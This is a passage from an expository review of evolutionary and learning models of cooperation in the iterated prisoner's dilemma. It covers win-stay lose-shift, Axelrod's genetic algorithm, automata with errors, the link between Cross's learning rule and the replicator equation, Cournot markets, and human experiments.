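Players who can respond only to the other player's last move can't use WSLS, which also requires them to remember their own. Four deterministic strategies remain: always defect, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and its opposite, which cooperates only with defectors. With the cost of cooperation at 0.6, Baek and colleagues found that the population tends to cycle, with tit-for-tat replacing always defect, unconditional cooperators replacing tit-for-tat, and defectors then returning. The population spends 62 percent of its time with always defect and 27 percent with tit-for-tat.

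Randomising helps these players cooperate when the cost is low, because it makes generous tit-for-tat possible. Players who remember their own moves gain nothing from randomising at low cost, because plain WSLS already works best, but they can cooperate more by randomising at high cost.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues took the same 16 strategies, with small errors, and tried to invade each uniform population with each of the other 15. They then tried to invade every stable mixture that resulted, and continued until no new populations appeared. This method includes lasting mixtures, which a method based only on complete takeovers would miss. WSLS succeeded in a wide range of prisoner's dilemmas, but it had many more rivals when the temptation to defect was high. Very ambitious versions of WSLS, whose users try to get a high payoff every time, were never evolutionarily stable.

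These models assume that mistakes are rare. A short calculation shows what happens to WSLS when they aren't. Suppose that everyone in an infinitely repeated donation game, including defectors, slips with probability ε on each move. Two WSLS players then cooperate in a fraction (1 + (1 − 2ε)³)/2 of their moves, while a WSLS player facing a defector cooperates exactly half the time. A lone defector earns less than the WSLS players around it only if

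b/c > 1 + 1/(1 − 2ε)².

The required ratio of b to c is the familiar 2 when mistakes are very rare. It rises to 2.04 with a 1 percent error rate, 2.23 with 5 percent, 2.56 with 10 percent and 3.78 with 20 percent. If b is three times c, WSLS resists defectors until the error rate reaches about 15 percent. Moderate noise needn't destroy a WSLS population when cooperation is very valuable, but a little noise is enough to destroy one when the ratio is barely above 2.

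Imhof and colleagues say their findings don't hold when players take turns, because WSLS players then no longer correct their mistakes.

### Breeding strategies as strings

With a longer memory, even one of only three rounds, there are far too many strategies to calculate the results for all of them. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, searched these strategies with a genetic algorithm, a procedure that the computer scientist John Holland modelled on biological evolution.

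Axelrod wrote each strategy as a string of 70 letters, all C or D. Sixty-four of them give the player's move after each possible three-round history. The other six give both players' moves in three imaginary earlier rounds, which serve as the history when the game begins. Tit-for-tat has a C in the 32 positions where the other player has just cooperated. WSLS also has 32 Cs, in the positions where both players have just made the same move. There are 2⁷⁰ possible strings, or about 10²¹.

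The algorithm started with 20 random strings and repeated these steps for 50 generations:

1. Each strategy played games of 151 moves against a set of opponents, using Axelrod's usual payoffs.
2. A strategy with an average score got one mating, a strategy one standard deviation above average got two, and a strategy one standard deviation below got none.
3. The chosen strategies formed random pairs, and each pair produced two offspring by crossover. The algorithm cut both parents' strings at the same place and swapped the pieces. If one parent is all Cs and the other all Ds, and the cut comes after the third letter, one offspring has three Cs followed by 67 Ds and the other has the reverse.
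4. Mutation changed a letter at random, on average once for every two offspring.

Crossover distinguishes this procedure from the models above, in which an offspring copies one parent or gets a random strategy. Crossover can combine one parent's good response to defection with the other's good opening.

### Fixed and changing opponents

In the first experiment, the opponents were always the same eight programs from the second tournament. Axelrod chose them because a strategy's scores against them accounted for 98 percent of the variation in tournament scores. Over 40 runs, most populations evolved strategies much like tit-for-tat. They made the same choice as tit-for-tat 95 percent of the time, and the median strategy scored about as well.

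Axelrod identified five responses that evolved in the vast majority of strategies. The table compares these responses with those of WSLS and gives the payoffs from the last three rounds, oldest first.

| Last three payoffs | Response that evolved | Tit-for-tat | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, R, R | C | C | C |
| R, R, S | D | D | D |
| T, S, R | C | C | C |
| S, R, R | C | C | C |
| P, P, P | D | D | C |

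Four of the five fit WSLS equally well, so only the last distinguishes the two strategies. A player who keeps cooperating after mutual defection loses points against an opponent who won't change. The eight programs couldn't evolve to become more cooperative, and with these payoffs WSLS was unlikely to do well anyway.

In 11 of the 40 runs, the median strategy did substantially better than tit-for-tat. These populations scored at least 450, compared with tit-for-tat's 428, and uninterrupted mutual cooperation would have earned 453. Their strategies defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, to test the opponent's response. They then exploited one of the eight programs and returned to cooperation with most of the others. No one had submitted a program to the tournament that could do this.

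Axelrod didn't conclude that these strategies were better than tit-for-tat in general. Their advantage depended on meeting a fixed proportion of exploitable opponents, and would disappear if those opponents became less common as they lost.

The 40 runs also show how much evolution can depend on its early steps. Opening with a defection lowers a player's score unless its strategy can already make use of the reply, so a population that had settled on a strategy like tit-for-tat rarely found the better one. Axelrod discovered that a better one existed only because he repeated the experiment. When he ran it 40 more times with a single parent for each offspring, only 5 populations did substantially better than tit-for-tat, compared with 11 in the first 40 runs. Recombination seems to have helped the search, though this difference is only modest evidence.

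In the second experiment, strategies played against the other 19 members of their own population. Cooperation first declined, because random strategies seldom respond to what the other player does, and the best reply to an unresponsive player is to defect. After 10 or 20 generations, some strategies began to reciprocate cooperation. They earned a lot from each other and lost little to defectors, so they spread, and average scores rose again. The ten runs followed this pattern.

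*The Genetic Algorithm and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hosp, 2004), a student replication, produced the same fall and recovery, with an extra stage. Between about generations 35 and 65 of one run, many players took turns exploiting each other. This earned them about 2.5 a round, more than mutual defection but less than the mutual cooperation that replaced it.

Hosp also varied the rates of mutation and crossover. Cooperation evolved in much the same way when both rates were between 1/256 and 1/20 per letter. At higher rates, the population made moves more or less at random. Mutation was the cause, since cooperation evolved at almost any crossover rate when there was no mutation. Without crossover, only a narrow range of mutation rates led to cooperation.

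Adding the two rates to the strings, so that they could evolve as well, didn't solve the problem. Under one way of coding them, mutation was stronger than selection and pushed both rates up to about 1/2, even though strategies with lower rates would have done better.

### Automata and mistakes

In *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Miller bred finite automata because a string that lists responses to the last three rounds can't represent a strategy that counts defections over a whole game. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a limited number of internal states, each of which specifies a move and which state comes next after the other player cooperates or defects. The automata evolved against one another, both with accurate reports of the other player's moves and with reports that could be wrong. Whether the reports could be wrong significantly affected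 which strategies evolved.

*Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (Ioannou, 2013) measured the effect of mistakes in more detail, using automata with up to eight states. A string of 25 numbers describes each automaton. The first number gives the starting state, and each state then has three numbers, which give its move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection), the next state if the other player cooperates, and the next state if the other player defects. Tit-for-tat needs two states, 1 0 1 and 0 0 1. The first state means "cooperate, stay in state 0 after cooperation, and go to state 1 after defection". For WSLS, the second state becomes 0 1 0, so the player keeps defecting against a cooperator and returns to cooperation after the other player defects.

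These automata respond to the other player's move and to their own state, rather than to the move they actually made. An automaton that defects by mistake therefore acts in the next round as if it had cooperated. Two WSLS automata still return to cooperation, but they need three rounds instead of two.

Each of Ioannou's populations contained 30 automata, which played 200-round games for 500 generations. The 20 highest scorers survived each generation, and ten mutated copies of successful automata replaced the rest. Players could err by making the wrong move or by misreading the other player's move. Ioannou ran 30 simulations at each error rate and noted which automaton prevailed.

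Always defect won half the simulations when misread moves and wrong moves each occurred at a rate of 2 percent. When only one kind of error occurred, it won half at a rate of about 3.9 percent for misread moves and 5.3 percent for wrong moves. Misread moves favour always defect because it ignores the other player's moves, whereas a cooperator who mistakes a defection for cooperation may keep cooperating and be exploited. At error rates of 1 percent or less, many different strategies won, and all of them responded to the other player's moves. Automata became simpler as errors became more common.

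The low threshold casts doubt on how easily cooperation evolves, but several features of the model make cooperation harder to establish. The populations start with random automata, so cooperation has to emerge among players who often defect. Ioannou used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, under which WSLS has no safe advantage over defectors. Doubling or tripling the mutation rate also strongly favoured always defect.

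### Evolutionary training as "reinforcement learning"

Some researchers describe the same kind of procedure as learning. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies to score well against a library of more than 170 opponents, mostly using evolutionary algorithms. By default, these algorithms kept a population of 40 candidate strategies and ran for 500 generations. In each generation, they retained the best ten and replaced the rest with variants made by crossover and mutation.

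Selection here means that a candidate plays its games, gets a score, and then stays or disappears. Unlike a Bush-Mosteller learner, it doesn't become more likely to repeat a move that scored well. Harper and colleagues use "reinforcement learning" more broadly, for methods that use rewards to find better behaviour, which would include most of the evolutionary models in this section.

In a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, strategies trained this way took the top 11 places, and tit-for-tat never won. The best strategy averaged 2.955 points a round. It chose each move from a lookup table, based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. The leading strategies didn't defect first, but they retaliated quickly against weaker opponents. Axelrod's most successful strings, by contrast, opened with a defection to test the other player, which suggests that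 the best opening depends on the opponents.

When Harper and colleagues trained deterministic strategies with a shorter memory of only one round, they got grim trigger rather than WSLS. They also used another search method to train a memory-one strategy that could randomise, and it ended up at (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). This strategy always continues mutual cooperation and cooperates about half the time after only the opponent defects. Like WSLS, it keeps defecting against a cooperator, but it rarely cooperates after mutual defection, the move that lets two WSLS players recover. That recovery helps less against a fixed set of opponents, many of which use different strategies, than in a population where WSLS players often meet each other.

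The goal of training also mattered. Harper and colleagues trained some strategies to take over a population in a Moran process rather than to earn a high score. Two of these learned a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that let them recognise copies of themselves. They won many matches in the tournament but weren't among the 15 highest scorers.

A model can also combine selection with learning during a player's life. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Nath and Al-amin, 2026) describes a framework in which players update a table of Q-values by ordinary Q-learning and their offspring inherit the table. Players can remember no rounds, one round or two rounds. A deterministic strategy with a two-round memory specifies a response to each of 16 possible histories, so there are 65,536 such strategies.

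With 100 players, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a 2 percent error rate, players cooperated in about 81 percent of moves. Strategies with a two-round memory made up 61 percent of the population, partly because a player who remembers two rounds can use tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single mistake goes unpunished.

Li and colleagues also report that all three two-round strategies they studied always took over a population of defectors, ten times as often as they would by chance. By chance alone, a group's probability of taking over equals its initial share, so the invaders presumably started as a tenth of the population. Taking over from that share is much easier than starting with one mutant, which can die out by bad luck even when selection favours it.

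In Li and colleagues' model, cooperation survived error rates of up to about 15 percent, far above the 2 percent at which always defect won half of Ioannou's simulations. Several differences between the models could explain this. In Li and colleagues' model, errors change only the moves players make, not what they see, and the two-round strategies can reciprocate from the start. Ioannou's automata had to evolve that ability from random strings.

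## How learning from experience differs from selection

When a group becomes more cooperative, its members may have learned from their own results, or cooperative strategies may have spread from one member to another. The cooperation rate doesn't show which happened. The table compares the two processes in their pure forms.

| | Learning from experience | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One player's chances of acting in each way | Each strategy's share of the population |
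| Whose payoffs count | The player's own | Each player's compared with other players' |
| What players must observe | Their own moves and payoffs | Nothing if strategies spread through births; another player's strategy and payoff if they spread through copying |
| Where new behaviour comes from | Trying other actions | Mutation and, in genetic algorithms, recombination |
| Time scale | Rounds or supergames within one life | Generations, or as fast as players copy |

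In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) object that copying requires players to reveal both their strategies and their payoffs, which is often unrealistic. Copying is even harder in repeated games, because a player's moves show only part of their strategy.

Exploration plays much the same role in learning as mutation does in evolution. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an exact version of this for a kind of Q-learning in which players choose higher-valued actions more often but never rule any out. If they update the values of all actions at once and in tiny steps, their choice probabilities follow the replicator equation plus a term that, like mutation, pushes all actions towards equal probability. However, a mutant with a bad strategy bears most of the resulting loss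 alone, while a learner bears the losses from all its own experiments.

### From Cross's rule to the replicator equation

The clearest link between the two processes comes from a learning rule that the economist John Cross proposed in 1973. A player who takes action i and earns a payoff u, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, changes the probabilities as follows:

- the probability of action i rises from pᵢ to pᵢ + αu(1 − pᵢ)
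- the probability of every other action j falls from pⱼ to pⱼ − αu·pⱼ

The learning rate α sets the step size. This is the Bush-Mosteller model with an aspiration level so low that no payoff counts as a loss.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed that such learning turns into the replicator equation when the steps become very small. The main step in the argument is to work out the average change in pᵢ over one round. Let uᵢ be the average payoff of action i against the other player's current behaviour. With probability pᵢ the player takes action i, which raises pᵢ by αuᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on average. With probability pⱼ the player takes some other action j, which lowers pᵢ by αuⱼpᵢ. Altogether,

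expected change in pᵢ = pᵢ·αuᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − Σ pⱼ·αuⱼpᵢ, summed over all j other than i.

Every term contains αpᵢ. Taking it outside leaves

expected change in pᵢ = α·pᵢ·(uᵢ − ū),

where ū is the player's average payoff over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. Apart from the constant α, this is the replicator equation with a probability in place of a population share.

The comparison arises because probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability of action i falls whenever another action earns something. The player never calculates an average or compares two actions. The factor pᵢ appears because players can reinforce only the actions they take, just as a strategy with few users leaves few offspring. An action whose probability reaches zero is never played again, like an extinct strategy in a population without mutation.

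Dividing Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 5 gives 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and both players cooperate half the time, so that each outcome occurs in a quarter of rounds.

| Last round | Rescaled payoff | Change in the chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.6 | +0.03 |
| CD | 0 | 0 |
| DC | 1 | −0.05 |
| DD | 0.2 | −0.01 |

The average change is −0.0075. The formula gives the same answer. Cooperating earns 0.3 on average and defecting earns 0.6, so the overall average is 0.45, and 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.45) = −0.0075.

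### What the result needs

Börgers and Sarin's result holds over a fixed span of time as the learning rate approaches zero, where halving the learning rate doubles the number of rounds in that span. If two Cross learners each start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, then under the replicator equation this probability falls to 0.1 after about 87 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, and after about 870 rounds at a rate of 0.01. Actual learners scatter around that path because their payoffs depend on chance. At the lower rate there are ten times as many random steps, but each is a tenth as large, so the variance of their sum is ten times smaller.

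Processes that share the same small-step limit can behave quite differently when steps are large. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three such processes in congestion games, where an option gets worse as more players choose it, as a road does with traffic. In the limit of small steps, all three follow the replicator equation and converge. With large steps, a model of biological competition still converged. Players who copied one another in proportion to payoff differences could converge, fail to settle or behave chaotically. A learning rule that weights actions exponentially by their past payoffs almost always became chaotic if the steps were large enough. Biological competition and copying are both forms of selection, so two forms of selection can differ from each other as much as either differs from learning.

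The limit on time matters because a single learner can get stuck. Suppose a Cross learner with a learning rate of 0.5 meets an unconditional cooperator and starts with equal chances of cooperating and defecting. Defecting always gives a higher payoff, so under the replicator equation its probability would rise to 1. But each round of cooperation gives the learner a payoff of 0.6, which makes cooperation more likely. The learner has about a 13 percent chance of never defecting, and so never learning that defection gives a higher payoff. With a learning rate of 0.1, that chance is only about 1 in 17,000.

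Ianni, in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement*, counts this kind of failure against Cross's rule, since learners should at least be able to find an equilibrium in which each player has a unique best action. Smaller steps make such failures less likely. *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates* (2012) studies one person choosing among actions with uncertain payoffs. It proves that learners with small steps reach the best action with high probability, and that those whose steps shrink at a suitable rate reach it with certainty. It also cites an earlier result that a finite population of imitators can settle entirely on an inferior action. Chance can therefore mislead a small population much as it misleads a learner who takes large steps.

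### Why losses break the link

Börgers and Sarin's result also depends on there being no losses. In an earlier version of their paper, they found that when their conditions fail, the replicator process still shapes learning, but so does probability matching, which means choosing an action in proportion to how often it succeeds instead of settling on the best one.

Robbins's gambler shows how this happens. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. If the gambler treats heads as a stimulus of 1 and tails as a stimulus of −1, the probability of tossing the better coin stops changing on average when

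p × 0.1 = (1 − p) × 0.5,

that is, when losses push the gambler away from each coin equally often. The solution is p = 5/6, whatever the learning rate. A strict win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) gambler also tosses the better coin five times in six. A gambler who follows Cross's rule ignores tails, so with small enough steps this gambler almost always ends up tossing only the better coin.

The same difference explains why the Bush-Mosteller learners with an aspiration level of 2, for whom mutual defection counts as a loss, kept cooperating about a third of the time, although cooperation would fall to zero under the replicator equation. WSLS is as far from the replicator equation as a learning rule of this kind can be, because its steps are as large as possible and losses count as much as wins. Results about selection therefore can't be used in place of results about how WSLS players adjust their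 moves.

### Reinforcing moves or whole strategies

Even where the link holds, its consequences depend on what players reinforce. If they reinforce the moves C and D, defection always earns more on average against a partner whose behaviour is fixed. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) applies Cross's rule to a very large population playing the prisoner's dilemma, and nearly everyone comes to defect.

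Suppose instead that they choose between tit-for-tat and always defect for a whole supergame, which lasts ten rounds on average. The average payoffs, and therefore the turning point, are the same as in the population of inherited strategies. Once the probability of choosing tit-for-tat exceeds 1/17, small-step learners become increasingly likely to choose it. Cooperation replaces defection because the learners are choosing strategies rather than single moves. In this case, selection between the same two strategies leads to the same outcome.

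Learning about strategies also does not determine which equilibrium players reach, which still depends a great deal on where they start. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) studies a family of gradual learning rules related to the replicator equation, applied to strategies with a long enough memory. For almost any pair of payoffs that the folk theorem allows, there are starting points from which players who learn in small steps will very probably earn close to those payoffs.

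If learning and selection can change average behaviour according to the same equation, an experimenter has to follow individuals to tell them apart. For example, half of one group might always use tit-for-tat and the other half always defect, while each member of a second group chooses between the two strategies with equal probability before every supergame. The groups would look the same if each person played only one supergame, but over several, only members of the second group would switch strategies. In *Reinforcement learning in population games*, Lahkar and Seymour (2013) use an equation that tracks how many members of a population of Cross learners hold each set of choice probabilities. The ordinary replicator equation is a special case of it.

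### The same algorithm within firms and between firms

When learning steps are small, learning favors actions with payoffs above the learner's own average, just as selection favors strategies with payoffs above the population average. In a small group whose members all interact together, the two processes can change behavior in opposite directions. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, demonstrated this with a genetic algorithm in a market where firms choose how much to produce.

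The more the firms produce in total, the lower the price. At the Cournot equilibrium, no firm can raise its profit by changing only its own quantity. At the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome, firms produce so much that the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. Vriend ran the algorithm in two ways. In social learning, each firm had one quantity, and the algorithm bred from the quantities of the more profitable firms. In individual learning, each firm had its own collection of possible quantities, and the algorithm bred from those that had earned that firm the most. Social learning led to the competitive outcome, and individual learning led to the Cournot equilibrium.

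A market with two firms shows why. Let the price be 100 minus total output, and let each unit cost 10.

| Firm A's output | Firm B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 35 | 30 | 35 | 875 | 750 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At the Cournot equilibrium, both firms produce 30. If A raises its output to 35, its profit falls by 25 and B's falls by 150. If A compares its new profit with its own past profits, it goes back to 30. But if the less successful firm copies the more successful one, B raises its output as well. This can repeat until both produce 45 and earn nothing.

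Biologists call behaviour spiteful when it harms its bearer but harms rivals more. The effect also appears in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a ten-round game, a defector earns 14 points against a tit-for-tat player's 9. If these two are the whole population, the tit-for-tat player has reason to copy the defector, although both would earn 30 by playing tit-for-tat. If a second tit-for-tat player joins and everyone plays everyone else, the tit-for-tat players average 19.5 points per game and the defector 14. In large populations of randomly matched pairs, the harm a player does to one opponent hardly affects the comparison of payoffs.

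Economists have disputed how general Vriend's result is. Arifovic and Maschek (2006), in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, point out that Arifovic found in 1994 that both kinds of learning led to the competitive outcome. Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, trace much of the disagreement to how firms evaluate quantities they haven't produced. In some models, firms calculate the profit from each quantity using the last price. With the price at 40, a firm would expect an output of 35 to earn 1,050, although producing that much would lower the price to 35 and the profit to 875. Such firms reach the competitive outcome even though they learn individually. They make the same mistake as prisoner's dilemma players who give full weight to missed payoffs.

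The outcome also depends on how social learning is designed. *On social learning and robust evolutionary algorithm design in economic games* reports a version that reaches the Cournot equilibrium, so knowing whether a model is "individual" or "social" isn't enough to predict its outcome. Vriend's two outcomes are therefore best seen as consequences of what each firm compares.

Economists use the term individual evolutionary learning for selection among ideas within one player's head. The player's own payoffs determine which ideas survive. *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot* (2024) adds concern for others' profits to such a model, fits it to an experiment with three-player markets and tests its predictions on new experiments. One prediction, about the effect of feedback, held in markets with three and four players but not two.

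### Selfish learners in a population

Vriend's firms earned more when each learned separately, but in the prisoner's dilemma, learners who look only at their own payoffs often do badly. Several studies have examined players who use gradient ascent, adjusting their strategy slightly in whatever direction would raise their own payoff fastest. When two such players keep adjusting to each other, they typically both end up defecting.

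McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2022), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, found that the same kind of learning can bring a large population to the highest possible average payoff, even though the players copy nobody and consider only their own payoffs. The players meet at random, one pair at a time, and learn only a little from each encounter. A poor outcome between two selfish learners can therefore depend on the same two players staying together, whereas in the aspiration models of Bendor and colleagues a lasting partnership made cooperation possible.

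In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) let all 2,500 players learn at the same time. Each player has a probability p (reciprocity) of cooperating after the other player cooperated and a probability q (forgiveness) of cooperating after the other defected. Unlike a Cross learner, each player knows which small change would most improve its average payoff against the whole population, but it doesn't foresee that others will change as well.

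Whether a player gains by cooperating more depends on how strongly others respond. If an opponent's probabilities are p and q, each extra cooperative move costs c and brings back b(p − q), because the opponent then becomes more likely to cooperate by p − q. Cooperating more therefore pays only if

p − q > c/b.

The difference p − q is 1 against tit-for-tat and 0 against both always-cooperate and always-defect, so a player gains nothing by cooperating more with either of the last two.

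Wolfe and Plotkin set b at 1 and c at 0.5, allowed a small chance of mistakes and gave the players random starting strategies. When everyone had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 but had the same average, it ended up playing generous tit-for-tat and forgiving about half of all defections, which is the safe limit of 1 − c/b.

Both populations at first became less cooperative, because defecting more often earns a higher score against random strategies, as it did among Axelrod's random strings. Fast learners soon lost both reciprocity and forgiveness. Slow learners had hardly changed by then, and some still had a high p.

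Once most opponents defect, these slow learners lose their forgiveness (q) but keep their reciprocity (p). A player who faces constant defection uses q in almost every round and p only when an opponent cooperates by mistake. With a mistake rate of 0.001, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity against defectors. The slow learners therefore end up close to tit-for-tat. If there are enough of them, cooperating more becomes profitable for everyone, and the defectors start to reciprocate too.

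Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates midway, when all forgiveness had disappeared. Populations that had started with unequal rates still reached generous tit-for-tat even when everyone then received the same rate, provided it was low enough. Making the rates unequal at that point did not prevent defection in populations that had started with equal rates. The outcome depended on how much reciprocity had survived the early decline.

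Unequal rates also made cooperation more durable. When the researchers disturbed the strategies of some players in a population playing generous tit-for-tat, reciprocity recovered in all 500 simulations with unequal rates and in none of the 500 with equal rates.

Variation in learning rates doesn't always produce cooperation. In groups of ten, outcomes were mixed, and at some low benefit-to-cost ratios no amount of variation produced cooperation. A population with equal learning rates also reached something like generous tit-for-tat when everyone's adjustments included a little random noise, but two noisy learners on their own still ended up defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin proved conditions under which a population without forgiveness ends in defection, but the evidence for the full route to generous tit-for-tat comes from simulations.

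Wolfe and Plotkin point out that populations of imitators with mutation tend to cycle between cooperation and defection, while their learners with unequal learning rates settle into stable behavior. Copying replaces one player's strategy with another's, so strategies that do badly for a while disappear, whereas a slow learner keeps a temporarily unprofitable habit until it becomes useful again. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because many of the models that cycle also include only a few strategies, which could account for part of the difference. Wolfe and Plotkin's players also ignore their own last move, so they can't use WSLS, the strategy that stops such cycles in the model of Imhof and colleagues.

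### Players who combine learning and copying

In some models, players use their own payoffs to decide whether to change and other players' payoffs to decide what to change to. *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2012) places cooperators and defectors on a grid. Players who reach their aspiration level keep their current behaviour. The others pick a neighbour at random and may copy that neighbour, depending on how the two players' payoffs compare.

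With low aspirations, almost everyone is content, so the initial mixture of cooperators and defectors largely survives however tempting defection is. With very high aspirations, nobody is ever content, so everyone keeps copying and defection takes over, as in the ordinary model of imitation on a grid. Cooperation does best at intermediate aspirations, because cooperators with enough cooperative neighbours are satisfied and don't change, while defectors surrounded by other defectors are dissatisfied and look for someone to copy. Under suitable conditions, cooperation spread from a single block of four cooperators to most of the grid.

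A dissatisfied win-stay-lose-learn player copies its neighbours, so it can't introduce behaviour that none of them shows. If they all defect, it can only copy defection, and cooperation can return only from the edge of a cooperative cluster. Two win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players who both defected in the last round, by contrast, return to cooperation on their own.

*Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021) addresses the problem that strategies are hard to observe. A newcomer watches a population in which everyone uses the same one of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. The newcomer sees only moves and works out which strategies could have produced them. Rather than copy the others, the newcomer adopts the strategy that should earn the most against those candidates.

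Mistakes reveal a player's strategy. If players err once in 100 moves, a newcomer who watches far more than 100 moves can identify the strategy they use. A newcomer who watches far fewer will probably see no mistakes, and so can't tell whether a population of defectors is using always defect, grim trigger or (0, 1, 1, 0), which means cooperating only when the players' last moves differed. If the newcomer considers all three equally likely, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) has the highest expected payoff as long as the benefit of cooperation is more than about 2.06 times its cost. A population can leave universal defection in this way because newcomers don't know how the defectors would respond to cooperation.

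A newcomer to a population of WSLS players sees constant cooperation, which could also come from players who always cooperate or who play (1, 1, 1, 0). WSLS is then the newcomer's best choice only if the benefit of cooperation is more than 4.5 times the cost. At lower ratios, exploiting possible unconditional cooperators looks more attractive, and the newcomer chooses (0, 0, 0, 1). The best reply to that strategy is to always defect. So if whole populations followed the newcomers' choices, those with benefit-to-cost ratios between 2.06 and 4.5 would cycle from defection to WSLS, then to (0, 0, 0, 1) and back to defection.

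The escape from defection depends heavily on what newcomers believe beforehand. Of the three strategies that look like defection, only (0, 1, 1, 0) has WSLS as its best reply. A newcomer who thought this odd strategy unlikely would have much less reason to choose WSLS. But Kim and colleagues show that WSLS can be the best choice for many other sets of beliefs, especially when cooperating requires little sacrifice.

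### How learning rules evolve

The capacity to learn is partly inherited, so selection can act on learning rules. In 1981 the biologist Calvin Harley argued that if no other rule can displace a learning rule, it must lead its users to the evolutionarily stable strategy of the games they play, one that resists any rare alternative. Harley also proposed a rule in which the probability of an action depends on its share of all payoffs received so far, with older payoffs counting for less. Roth and Erev's model, which uses propensities and forgetting, is very similar.

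Alasdair Houston and other biologists disputed both the general argument and the merits of that rule. Learning takes time, and the users of a rule that eventually finds the best behaviour may lose so much before then that a cruder but faster rule displaces it. Repeated games also have many equilibria, so even if a successful rule must lead to a stable strategy, this is little help in predicting how much its users will cooperate.

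Selection can also favour players who don't learn. When R was 48 and δ was 0.9, pairs of Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated in 66 percent of their moves on average. If a Q-learner is instead paired with someone who always plays tit-for-tat, its partner's strategy never changes, and with enough exploration it should learn that its best reply is steady cooperation. The tit-for-tat player would then earn about 48 a round, more than Q-learners typically earn with each other. In a population made up entirely of tit-for-tat players, however, one mistaken defection still sets off a cycle of retaliation.

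Researchers can let the tendency to copy evolve in the same way. *Model 18*, a teaching simulation on the evolution of social learning, starts with a population in which everyone learns individually. Players with higher fitness have more offspring, who inherit their parent's way of learning, and mutation occasionally turns an individual learner into a copier or the reverse. Copiers avoid the effort of learning individually but rely on others to do it. Their advantage therefore shrinks as they become more common, particularly if the environment changes and they copy behaviour that no longer works.

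Imhof and colleagues' calculation for the donation game can also be read as a contest between learning rules, because a WSLS player inherits its rule but uses it to react to its own payoffs in every round. Where WSLS wins, selection has favoured players who repeat a move after a good result and switch after a bad one. Players who responded to the same results by Cross's rule, which reinforces one move at a time, would drift towards defection.

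## Whether people play win-stay, lose-shift in the prisoner's dilemma

After Nowak and Sigmund reported in 1993 that win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) succeeded in evolutionary simulations, biologists began to test whether people use the rule. Early experiments seemed to show that many do, but later experiments with many more players have found very few who do.

### The early experiments

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski reported an early experiment in *Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996). According to a textbook summary, Frozen Evolution's *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*, the players were 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern who played for money and didn't know the theory of the game. They differed most in what they did after DC, when they had just defected against a cooperator. One group almost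 always cooperated next, as a generous tit-for-tat player would. A group about twice as large almost always defected again, as a WSLS player would, and Wedekind and Milinski called these players Pavlovian. Frozen Evolution adds that both groups also nearly always did what their strategy required after the other three outcomes.

The students played both the simultaneous game, where WSLS should do better in theory, and the alternating game, where generous tit-for-tat should. They kept to the same strategy in both. Pavlovian players appeared to do better in the simultaneous game. Neither strategy described the students' play exactly, because they also used information from earlier rounds. They earned more than either simple strategy would have.

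Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether memory affects which strategy people use. WSLS takes slightly more memory than tit-for-tat because players must also remember their own last move. Some students played without interruption, and most of them used Pavlovian strategies. Others had to turn over two of 32 cards after each round, looking for matching pairs. More of these students played like generous tit-for-tat players, and there was a trade-off between doing well in the game and doing well at the cards.

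Later work supports a link between memory and strategy, but it does not necessarily mean that people with memory to spare play WSLS. Rossetti and Hilbe describe a 2014 experiment by Duffy and Smith that used the same card task. Players responded to earlier moves whether the task was hard or easy, but only those with the easy version seemed to consider moves further back. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) found that people used strategies less well when they had to keep updating other information in memory, but not when they only had to hold it there.

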